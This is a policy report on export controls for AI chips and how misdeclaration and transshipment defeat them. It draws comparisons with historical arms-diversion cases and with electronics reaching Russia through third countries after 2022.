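# Misdeclaration, transshipment and export controls on AI chips

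## How an AI server is exported, and where a false statement can enter

An export control is a law that bars certain goods from leaving a country, or from reaching certain buyers abroad, without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Companies train and run large AI models on these chips, most of which are Nvidia's, and the controls also cover the servers that contain them. They mainly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, gives military reasons for them. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists weapons design, military planning and autonomous military systems among China's military uses of such chips.

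AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, and BIS cannot track each one around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for the job. Export controls therefore rely on what exporters and buyers declare about what the goods are, who will use them and where they will stay. A false statement about any of these to customs or a licensing authority is a misdeclaration. Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or country other than the one on the declaration or licence. Transshipment means sending goods to their final destination through a third country. It is common in lawful trade, but smugglers also use it to hide where the goods are going.

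The first controls, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that roughly matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100 in both computing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which exchange data more slowly (Grunewald and Aird, *AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). BIS rewrote the performance test a year later (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had made to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Since 15 January 2026, officials have judged exports of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Few H200s are being shipped to China now. Beijing held back import approvals,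 and on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### From Nvidia to a data centre in Malaysia

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia sells them to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. A builder may put eight H100s in one server, as in the Super Micro model that Grunewald and Aird give as an example. Some customers buy the server directly from the builder. In other cases, the builder sells it to one of the few big distributors (Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with end customers, so the distributor sells the server to one of many small resellers around the world. The reseller then sells it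 to a data centre operator, for example in Malaysia.

The paperwork starts with the Malaysian operator, which sends the reseller a purchase order. The reseller then sends one to the distributor, and so on up to Nvidia. Each order identifies the seller's own customer, but not necessarily any later buyer. If a sale of AI chips or servers needs a licence, the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the applicant to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

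Before shipping, a careful seller asks the buyer to sign an end-use statement, also known as an end-user certificate. BIS recommends that it include the customer's role in the deal, the address where the servers will run, the headquarters of the end user and of its ultimate parent company, and a promise to follow US rules in any resale. BIS lets sellers keep using their existing forms.

When the server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information through the government's Automated Export System. This export filing lists the parties, the value, the destination and the codes that classify the goods, and the system returns a number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read the filings, but the public cannot. The airline issues an air waybill, which travels with the shipment and describes its contents and the parties.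 On arrival, the importer files an import entry with Malaysian customs, mainly for duty and trade statistics. If the data centre keeps good records, it adds a receiving report and an entry in its inventory log.

The US filing covers only one shipment. If the server later flies from Malaysia to Shenzhen, the new exporter deals with Malaysian customs and files nothing in the US system, although US law still applies to the server. Avellar and Grunewald quote US agencies' phrase for this, "the law follows the goods".

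The answers in these papers determine whether BIS reviews the sale in advance. A January 2025 rule would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An ordinary Malaysian company could therefore buy the server without a licence until 19 November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. Before then, a company in Malaysia already needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. That condition dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after exporters asked whether it still held. The exporter would learn where the company and its parent had their headquarters largely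 from the company itself, and if the answer was false, BIS never received a licence application.

### Two codes for one machine

The export filing classifies the server in two different ways. One code is the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which indicates whether BIS controls an item. For AI chips the relevant entry is 3A090, and it turns on performance. BIS measures this as "total processing performance" (TPP):

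TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because data sheets conventionally count each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip with a data-sheet rating of 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Dividing TPP by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres gives its performance density. The thresholds, from the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the federal regulations, are these:

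| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density test covers small chips that a buyer could use in large numbers in place of a few big ones. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its logic covers 270 square millimetres or less. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both paragraphs if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The ceiling for case-by-case treatment of sales to China is a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the main threshold of 4,800.

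A computer's export classification depends on the chips inside it. If it contains a chip that exceeds the control threshold, it belongs under ECCN 4A090 or one of the entries ending in ".z", which BIS uses for equipment from other categories that contains such a chip. Servers, for instance, can fall under 5A992.z.

Customs authorities use a different code, from the international Harmonized System (HS), which depends on the type of goods. Subheading 8542.31 covers processors and controllers in the form of integrated circuits, including bare GPUs (the kind of processor Nvidia sells for AI). Subheading 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) places a GPU in its own housing there. Whole servers go under 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers.

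That last subheading is very broad. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection accepted the importer's proposed code, 8471.50.0150, for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs in each. The first six digits of the code are international and the rest are American. Three days later, in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), the agency put the Dell PowerEdge R7625, a general-purpose database server with one or two ordinary processors and room for up to six GPUs, under the same ten digits. It has also placed gaming PCs there.

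So a rack of 72 top-end AI chips and a database server with none can have exactly the same customs code. The Dell model can keep the same code from one order to the next, even though it falls below the thresholds in the table with only ordinary processors and becomes a controlled server with controlled GPUs in its slots. An officer who has only the HS code cannot tell whether a machine needs a licence. The ECCN would indicate this, but the exporter fills it in.

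### What the seller has to know

Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the goods unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. The regulations define knowledge as awareness of a fact or of a high probability that it is true. The authorities may infer awareness of a high probability when somebody has consciously disregarded the evidence. The law firm Hughes Hubbard thinks BIS is preparing to rely more on the high-probability standard, as the title of *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* indicates.

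Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a firm that sees nothing odd may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in its own filings, with no duty to verify it. A red flag is BIS's term for an abnormal circumstance that points to a wrong user, use or destination. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If there is a red flag, the seller has to inquire and reassess all the information in light of the answers. If doubts remain, it should drop the deal or put the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. If it sells anyway, BIS may treat it as having known of the problem.

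A company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding information about a sale. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a firm may be liable even if a salesperson's concerns go no further.

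In 2025 BIS added eleven red flags specific to AI chips. Several concern whether the customer is a plausible buyer: it received no advanced chips before October 2022, its address is a home or a law office, or the operator of its data centre cannot confirm that the site has the power and cooling to run the servers. BIS also advises sellers to check when the customer was founded and to take extra care with data centres of ten megawatts or more.

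There is a reasonable case for a standard like this. A builder cannot audit buyers several resales away, and if it had to answer for every resale, it might well stop selling through resellers. But a dishonest buyer whose papers all agree with one another may raise no red flag, and without one the seller does not have to check the papers.

Enforcement is also weaker abroad. A foreign reseller who knowingly diverts a server breaks US law, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment by the Justice Department and then extradition. The reseller's records are abroad too, and US officials may not be able to obtain them without the other government's help. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and companies can hide behind their corporate structures. They think such checks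 alone would work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

### Five statements that can be false

The papers that go with a server together contain five claims that matter for export control: what the goods are, who is buying them, where they are going, what the buyer will use them for, and that the goods are still at their destination after delivery. The known cases of diversion depended on one or more of these claims being false.

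A false description of the goods is in principle the easiest false statement to test, because a laboratory can measure a chip's performance. BIS made such testing a condition of case-by-case review for H200 exports to China. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the performance of a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves. The server on its way to Malaysia goes through no such test, and the seller writes the description on its papers.

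The buyer's identity is harder to verify. The name on the purchase order may belong to a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer, or a genuine business may conceal who owns it. BIS advises sellers to examine ownership, ask new customers for a business licence and watch for addresses that match those of firms on US restriction lists. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding automated searches of corporate filings for hidden links, though they note that these searches screen customers before a sale and cannot monitor them afterwards.

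A declared destination is false if the parties intend from the start to send the goods on. The air waybill into Kuala Lumpur looks the same whether or not they intend this, so BIS treats an unknown installation address as a red flag and suggests getting written confirmation from the data centre that the end user may operate there.

A false statement can also concern who uses the server, even when its declared location is correct. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, might give its own name and address truthfully but lie about its clients. BIS wants such companies to attest that they do not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A seller can do little to check this, since no goods move when a neocloud takes on a new client.

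Unlike the other claims, the claim that the server stays where it was delivered can be true on the day the buyer signs and false six months later. US records give little evidence of whether it is still true. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips have gone to a customer in total, and the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log, as Avellar and Grunewald note. They note an exception for Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance, who must keep such logs and report twice a year. To check on servers anywhere else, BIS generally has to send someone to look, which it calls an end-use check.

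## False end-user certificates in the arms and nuclear trade

An end-use statement for an AI server is a promise from the company buying it. In the arms trade the promise usually comes from a government, on a certificate that an official has signed, and exporting states have relied on such certificates for decades. These certificates can mislead in three ways. A broker can forge one in the name of a government that knows nothing about the order. An official can sign a real certificate knowing that the arms will go elsewhere. Or a government can sign in good faith and pass the arms on years later. A call to the supposed issuer exposes a forgery, but a corrupt official will confirm his own signature, and no check before shipment can detect a transfer that a government decides on years later.

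### Ukrainian arms for Burkina Faso

The UN Security Council placed Liberia under an arms embargo in 1992. It later imposed another on the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group in neighbouring Sierra Leone that Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, was arming. Neither could buy weapons openly, so their arms had to leave Europe on papers that named a different recipient.

A United Nations expert panel (2000) reconstructed one such delivery. On 10 February 1999 Lieutenant-Colonel Gilbert Diendéré, head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard, signed a certificate that authorised a company in Gibraltar to buy weapons for the sole use of the country's defence ministry and named Burkina Faso as the final destination. Ukraine then licensed its state arms company, Ukrspetsexport, to make the sale, and on 13 March a cargo plane landed in Ouagadougou with 68 tons of weapons, including surface-to-air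 missiles. Three days later a private jet owned by Leonid Minin, an arms dealer and business partner of Taylor's, began carrying the weapons to Liberia. The jet had a VIP cabin and little room for cargo, so it made at least six loaded flights before the end of the month.

Burkina Faso denied re-exporting anything and showed the panel weapons that it said came from the shipment. The panel, which had a day-by-day record of the jet's movements, concluded that most of the cargo had gone to Liberia.

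Accounts differ on whether the certificate was real. IANSA's *Gun Trafficking* (2007), a campaign group's account of the deal, calls it forged. But a member of the panel went to Ukraine and confirmed the sequence of events there. McMahon (2001), a Radio Free Europe correspondent at the UN, also reported that the panel regarded Ukraine's certificates from Burkina Faso as legitimate. Burkina Faso disputed the re-export but not the purchase. The certificate was therefore most likely genuine, and Ouagadougou would probably have confirmed it if Ukrainian officials had called. It is unclear what Diendéré knew when he signed, but most of the arms began to leave after three days, which suggests that somebody had planned the onward shipment before the first one.

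In a second Ukrainian sale, most of the cargo was diverted even though the exporter made checks. In July 2000 Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire on a certificate signed by General Robert Gueï, then the head of state. According to Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001), Ukraine said that it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative to accompany the flight. These precautions failed because Gueï was a party to the scheme. His signature was genuine and the plane did land in Côte d'Ivoire, but most of the cargo then went to Liberia on another aircraft. Someone would have had to stay with the ammunition or come back to check on it to detect the diversion.

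The consequences were slight. Italian police arrested Minin in August 2000 and found about 1,500 documents on deals in oil, timber and arms. IANSA reports that the courts could not prosecute him for trafficking because the arms had never passed through Italy. The UN panel criticised Ukraine for a lack of diligence. It also criticised Burkina Faso, which had joined a West African moratorium on small arms imports only months before the deal. Burkina Faso responded by proposing that the Security Council supervise its arms imports for three years, and the panel endorsed the idea.

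### Forged certificates from Guinea

In October 2001, a later UN panel reported forgeries on a much larger scale. They came from Pecos, a front company in Guinea that posed as a buyer for the Guinean defence ministry. The panel found that Pecos had played a part in every arms shipment to Liberia that the panel studied, according to *Joy Slovakia linked with illegal arms to Africa* (Nicholson, 2001). Guinea said it had ordered none of the arms. One arms dealer told the panel that a Pecos certificate took 24 hours to obtain and cost $50,000, and he named Peter Jusko, a Slovak broker, as a main supplier. Jusko denied any knowledge of the certificates and blamed a Russian partner and the network of the arms trafficker Victor Bout.

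The panel thought that Pecos might not have survived if even one exporting country had tried to verify the certificates' claim that Guinea was the buyer. According to Human Rights Watch, few governments tried because the sales brought in foreign currency, and if the arms later reached an embargoed buyer, the exporting government could say it had sold them legally to someone else.

Several parties could have questioned where two Kyrgyz combat helicopters were going. Kyrgyzstan sold them to Pecos on the basis of a forged Guinean certificate. They then went to a state-owned repair company in Slovakia under a contract that a Kyrgyz general had signed, supposedly for his government. The government said it knew nothing about the contract. Slovak law at the time exempted repairs from arms export licensing, so no official examined the destination. The repair company's representatives told researchers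 for Human Rights Watch's *Illegal Dealings* that it made no checks of its own because Slovak military officials had introduced the general. The first helicopter left in August 2000, officially for Kyrgyzstan. The UN panel strongly suspected that it went to Liberia but could not prove this.

Slovak customs stopped the second helicopter at the airport in February 2001. By then foreign intelligence had apparently tipped off the government, and civil aviation officials had found inconsistencies in the request to fly it out. That August, Jusko and a Namibian military attaché visited the repair company with a new certificate that listed the helicopter as Namibian property. It was dated five weeks after the seizure and misspelled the name of Pecos. The company applied for an export licence anyway, again without checking. Slovakia closed the repair exemption in December 2001.

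These schemes were exposed largely because a flight produces papers for several different offices. A certificate may satisfy the licensing authority, but the crew also needs permission to land wherever the plane is actually going. In late 2000 Uganda authorised a flight of arms from Entebbe to Guinea for the Guinean defence ministry, but the flight plan gave the destination as Monrovia, the Liberian capital, and Ugandan customs seized the cargo. In 2002 UN experts found the same contradiction in another deal (UN News, 2002). The cargo manifests listed arms for Nigeria, while the requests to fly the same aircraft to Liberia listed "mining drilling equipment". The Nigerian certificates were false, and the Nigerian company that had used them did not exist.

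The 2001 panel compared such papers. Its chairman told the UN Security Council's *4405th meeting* (2001) that it had collected contracts, overflight requests, cargo manifests, pilots' logbooks and insurance documents, and had travelled to 36 countries. This method is good for finding out what happened, but it took six months, and the arms had long since arrived.

No common rules existed on what a certificate had to contain or who could sign one, so the panel's main remedy was a standard certificate. According to the United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001), it would carry the signing authority's name, address and telephone number, along with details of the brokers and their licences. This would have made forgery harder and given exporters a number to call, which would have been roughly enough in the Pecos cases but would not have helped in General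 Gueï's. At the meeting where the panel presented its report, Singapore's representative complained that successive panels kept naming the same networks and nobody acted on the findings.

### Heckler & Koch's rifles for Mexico

From 2005, the German arms maker Heckler & Koch sold assault rifles and submachine guns to an office of the Mexican defence ministry, which resold them to police forces in the Mexican states. Germany's foreign ministry objected to supplying some of those states because it expected human rights abuses there. To get its licences, the company had to attach end-use declarations, which were official Mexican documents rather than forgeries. Such declarations usually name only a country, but these listed the individual states that would receive the weapons.

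According to the findings set out by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2021), the lists of Mexican states were false. Mexican officials issued them at the prompting of people who worked for the company, and left out the states that Germany objected to. In January 2007 a team leader and the company's sales agent planned to tell the Mexican side which states to name. Between May 2006 and June 2009 weapons and accessories worth €3.73 million went to states deliberately left out of the declarations. According to the local news site NRWZ, the case involved about 4,500 weapons, some of which went to four barred states.

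The declarations were genuine documents from the right authority, but they were false when the officials signed them. The economics ministry and the export control office BAFA, which each had to license the sales, trusted them. The deception came to light only after the German peace campaigner Jürgen Grässlin filed a criminal complaint in 2010, using information from inside the company.

In February 2019 the regional court in Stuttgart convicted a former head of sales and a clerk at Heckler & Koch for their parts in exporting goods under licences the company had obtained by deception. It gave them suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months, acquitted the other defendants, and ordered the company to surrender the full €3.73 million.

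The prosecutors appealed because they wanted convictions under a stricter law. Germany requires two licences for weapons of war, one from the ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and one from BAFA under the general foreign trade law. The prosecutors argued that weapons that went to a barred state had left Germany without a valid war weapons licence. The Federal Court rejected this argument in March 2021.

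The first was the wording of the licence, in which the ministry had specified end use in Mexico without naming any state. The declarations were a precondition for the licence, but the Stuttgart court had found that they were not part of it, and the Federal Court saw no error in that. A rifle that ended up in the wrong Mexican state therefore still met the licence's requirement of end use in Mexico.

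The court's second reason was that, under German administrative law, a licence obtained with false papers is unlawful but remains in force until the authority withdraws it. The foreign trade law treats an exporter who uses such a licence as if he had none. The War Weapons Control Act has no such clause, and the court said that only the legislature could add one.

Both defendants were acquitted over one of the orders, for 370 assault rifles. Deceiving the ministry was not a crime under the war weapons law, so the false declaration was criminal only if it had influenced BAFA's decision. BAFA did not require a declaration for this order and never learned what was in the one the ministry had received. It issued its own licence as a formality once the ministry had granted one.

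ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021) presents the ruling as proof of deadly gaps in German export controls. That criticism seems fair as applied to the statute, but the drafting of the licence may also have been part of the problem. The ministry could have tried to name the permitted states in the licence, although the court left open whether that would have been lawful. American rules are tighter on this point because a BIS licence covers only the transaction described in the application and its supporting documents. A buyer's false statement about where the goods will go is therefore harder to separate from the licence.

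The financial penalty held up better than the criminal charges. Heckler & Koch argued that its directors had acted in good faith, but the court ruled that this was no defence and refused to let the company deduct the cost of making the weapons. The remaining question concerned €690,699 from sales for which the time limit on prosecution had passed. The court upheld the whole sum in March 2024 (Himmelheber, 2024, *Mexiko-Verfahren*).

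### Centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*

The older case most similar to the trade in AI servers involved no government certificate. In the early 2000s, the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was supplying Libya with equipment to enrich uranium. Gas centrifuges, which do the enriching, need thousands of precisely made metal parts. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made many of these parts to order for a trading company in Dubai.

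The Malaysian manufacturer said it had not known what the parts were for, and the Malaysian police accepted this in a February 2004 report. On paper the customer was an ordinary business in a trading hub, and the parts could pass for oil and gas components. Malaysia had no general export control law for dual-use goods at the time, so no licensing officer had to ask about their intended use. The goods went to Dubai, and from there five containers, described as used machine parts, continued towards Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*.

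American and British intelligence had been watching the network. In October 2003 the ship's owner, at the German government's request, diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised the work in Malaysia, later said that he had tipped off the Americans. Even with this intelligence, the search missed another container of centrifuge parts, which Libya reported receiving in March 2004.

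The seizure added to the pressure on Libya, which announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, though secret talks had begun months earlier. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The penalties for those involved were modest. Malaysia held B. S. A. Tahir, the network's main organiser in Dubai, without trial until 2008. A Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and their father in 2012, but they had already spent so long in custody that they did not return to prison. Malaysia passed an export control law in 2010.

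The checks that might have caught a Pecos certificate would not have worked here. There was no ministry to call, and the company in Dubai existed and had placed the order. A customs officer who opened a crate would have seen machined aluminium, and without training he would probably not have recognised it as part of a centrifuge. An exporter could have uncovered the scheme by identifying the Dubai company's customer, but Malaysian law did not require that.

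### Inspections after delivery

Switzerland began to inspect arms after delivery because Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war in 2012. Swiss investigators traced them to a 2003 sale to the United Arab Emirates, which had promised not to re-export them but had given some to Jordan, from where they reached Syria. The declaration was genuine, and nobody has shown that the Emirates planned to break the promise when they signed it. Switzerland then tightened the declarations it requires from buyers and gave itself the right to inspect war material at their premises.

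Swiss inspectors used that right in 2018, when they went to Lebanon to look for 40 rifles and submachine guns that Switzerland had delivered two years earlier. They found nine, and Switzerland stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon. The inspectors did not recover the missing guns, and preventing further deliveries is probably the most that such a visit can achieve.

Germany started inspections later, partly because of the Mexican affair. Its first, in 2017, was of sniper rifles in India. It has inspected only a few deliveries a year since, and the early visits found the weapons where they should have been. This is weak evidence that German arms stay with their declared buyers, because the buyers had agreed to the inspections in advance and knew they were coming. The inspections also exclude everything Germany sold before it introduced the scheme.

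The United States runs a much larger programme, Blue Lantern, which the State Department began in 1990 for arms sold by private companies. Embassy staff check the buyer before the department issues a licence, or look for the goods after delivery. In a typical year of the 2010s they closed several hundred cases and found something wrong in roughly a fifth to a third. The most common problems included buyers who knew nothing about the order, companies that nobody could find, and parties missing from the licence. The department can then refuse or revoke the licence, put the company on a watch list or refer the case for prosecution.

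Officials choose cases because something looks suspicious, so that share depends as much on how well they choose as on how common diversion is. It does not mean that a fifth or more of American arms exports are diverted. Several hundred cases are also a small part of the tens of thousands of licence applications the department receives each year. Still, officials who visit a suspicious buyer quite often find that the papers were wrong. Many of those visits take place before shipment, when the department can still stop the sale.

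### How far the comparison with chips goes

An exporting state can refuse further sales to a government that signs a false end-user certificate, as happened to Lebanon, but a company that resells AI servers can close and start again under another name. For many larger licensed exports to China, BIS requires an end-user statement issued by the Chinese commerce ministry. A private company's statement in Malaysia or Singapore has no government behind it, so the closest BIS can come to checking with a ministry is to investigate the company.

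Investigators also have an advantage when the signatory is a private company rather than a state official. No Mexican official stood trial in Stuttgart, and General Gueï was a head of state. US prosecutors can charge a company that lies about a server, and the company has bank accounts, freight invoices and managers who may travel.

The arms and chip trades also differ in licensing. Almost every weapons export needs a licence, so even a forged certificate has to pass an official who could, in principle, call to verify it. For years, no such official reviewed most sales of AI servers to South-East Asia, so in this respect the chip trade is more like the trade in centrifuge parts than the trade in rifles.

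AI servers are easier to inspect than ammunition. Soldiers fire ammunition in training, so an inspector who finds an empty store cannot tell whether the rounds were used or diverted. A server has a serial number and sits in a rack for years, drawing a lot of electricity, so it should be simple to demand an explanation for a missing one. But the inspector must confirm that the machines on display are the ones on the invoice, and checks on chip buyers have had trouble with this.

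## Electronics for Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries banned exports to Russia of electronics used in its weapons. This is the largest recent attempt to control small, valuable goods that many firms trade every day. A wholesaler in Istanbul, for instance, can usually buy capacitors without an export licence. By early 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had found almost 2,800 foreign components in Russian weapons. According to the analysis site Re: Russia (2024), 72% of them were American, 6% Swiss, 5% Japanese and 4% Chinese.

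### Fifty customs codes

BIS, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a Common High Priority List of the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. It names 50 types of goods by six-digit HS code, and BIS ranks them in four tiers. The first tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits. The lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, other electronic components, bearings, optical parts and machine tools.

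The codes help people who see only the paperwork. A customs officer in Kazakhstan or a payments clerk in Istanbul may not know a chip's ECCN, but can check the HS code on an invoice against a list of 50. Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*, a compliance guide, says the codes are meant for exporters' own checks and for action by customs in partner countries. BIS also urged exporters to get signed end-user statements for nine of the codes, though Mohawk Global's *BIS Urges Companies to Require End User Statements to Prevent Diversion* explains that the law did not require them.

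The list includes the codes for bare GPUs (8542.31) and whole servers (8471.50), so both AI servers and office machines can match it. To make it harder for exporters to declare banned items under neighbouring codes, BIS added 522 codes to its Russia controls in June 2024, extending them to every code in 18 more tariff chapters. It expected this to bring only five more licence applications a year, presumably because hardly anyone was still selling these goods to Russia openly.

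### New routes

Before the war, Russia bought most of its first-tier chips from the Netherlands. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts those purchases at about $20 million a month in 2021 and $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. Direct sales from the countries imposing the controls then almost stopped, and China's share of Russia's imports of listed goods rose from 25–30% to 75–85%.

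Part of the shift in Russia's electronics imports after 2022 was China selling its own products in place of Western ones. By 2023, Chinese exporters had replaced nearly all the lost volume of static converters, which are power-supply equipment. They could not do the same for processors and some other integrated circuits, so Hong Kong took over that trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, think this could mean that most of these chips are still Western-made. Even so, Hong Kong sells Russia less of the first-tier goods each month than Dutch suppliers alone used to.

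Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia and five other former Soviet countries reached $586 million in 2023, five times the pre-war level, according to trade data in Today in the Markets (2024). The United Arab Emirates supplied about 5% of Russia's listed imports that year, but it publishes no trade statistics by product, so nobody can trace these shipments through its data. Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand for bearings and optical parts. Malaysia's sales of these goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

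Estimates of how much Russia still imported differ by a factor of about two. KSE Institute (2024), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, counted $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. For the whole year, FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* gives $12.5 billion, 2% below the pre-war level. Risinger and colleagues, also at KSE Institute, found that imports were down by more than half for an extended period.

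The counts probably differ because they use different records. The earlier ones could use Russian customs data on individual shipments, which became incomplete after 2023. The later ones add up the exports that Russia's trading partners report. Risinger and colleagues warn that this undercounts the trade, and that China and Hong Kong are two important sources of the gap. The higher figures are therefore probably closer to the truth for 2023. But they measure the value of the goods, and because prices had risen, Russia was getting fewer goods for the same money.

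### Goods that never reached Kazakhstan

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. In 2022, exports to all three from the EU and the UK rose sharply. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, tested whether this had to do with sanctions. They took monthly exports by six-digit HS code from January 2017 to December 2023 and estimated, in simplified form:

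log(exports) = β × after × type × destination + fixed effects

Here "after" marks the months since the EU sanctioned a product, "type" is the product's category (dual-use, industrial, luxury or unsanctioned), and "destination" separates Russia and the three neighbours from the rest of the world. The fixed effects remove anything that affects a country's total imports in a given month, or a product's sales everywhere. β therefore measures only the extra change in trade in sanctioned goods, and would be unaffected if Kazakhstan's economy grew or its importers bought more of everything.

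Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell 26–89% below the level predicted by the trend in other goods, depending on the type. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose 25–45% above the predicted level, and the neighbours' own exports of these goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. Exports of sanctioned and other goods had moved in parallel before the war, and the new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

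Some of these goods entered a third country. A Kazakh wholesaler may import a German router, clear it through customs and sell it to Moscow, often without breaking any Kazakh law. Other goods entered the third country only on paper. A lorry bound for Kazakhstan can drive through Russia and leave its cargo there, so the goods never reach the destination named on the European export declaration. Chupilkin and colleagues found these cases by comparing the exports that European countries recorded with the imports that the three neighbours recorded. The two had normally been almost equal, but in 2022 the ratio of imports to exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points. In each of 2022 and 2023, over $2 billion of recorded exports, about half of the additional trade, had no matching import record.

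Some of that gap could be bad record-keeping, but that would not explain why the gap opened suddenly in 2022 and was wider for sanctioned goods. The gap was about a tenth as large for other neutral neighbours outside the customs union, probably because officials there register whether goods have left Russia. A search for sanctioned goods declared as similar exempt ones found no sign that this mattered much in aggregate.

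Catching the wholesaler requires finding out who his customers are, while catching the missing lorry requires only a request for proof of import. A ban on transit through Russia would stop the lorry scheme at the European border. The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. The missing trade in dual-use goods then shrank somewhat relative to other goods, but the total did not fall below $2 billion that year. Chupilkin and colleagues think the growing threat of sanctions on intermediaries also contributed to the relative decline.

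The additional trade through Russia's neighbours offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact overall, but more than half for many individual products, according to the 2025 version of *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov 2025). Risinger and Hilgenstock also see little evidence of large-scale rerouting through the customs union, apart from a rise in network equipment. The route has stayed open, however. EU exports of all goods to the three countries in January to May 2025 were 2.2 times the pre-sanctions level, according to the Gaidar Institute (2025) in Moscow. Shipments of some listed goods from Central Asia to Russia also grew in 2025, according to a report described in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*.

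### What Russia paid

If the controls make goods harder to get, Russia should pay more for them than other buyers do. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate this price premium month by month for each listed product. On Chinese goods it reached about 300% in 2025, meaning Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium relative to world market prices stayed below 50% for most of the war. The figures differ because they use different benchmarks and because some non-Chinese suppliers sold to Russia at little or no premium.

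Other researchers found smaller price increases. In *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study, Korhonen and Simola (2025) report that unit prices of sanctioned goods rose even from countries that imposed no sanctions. By their figures, cited in Fortune (2025), China's export prices to Russia rose by 87% from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9% elsewhere. The value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so value alone is a misleading measure of how many bearings Russia received.

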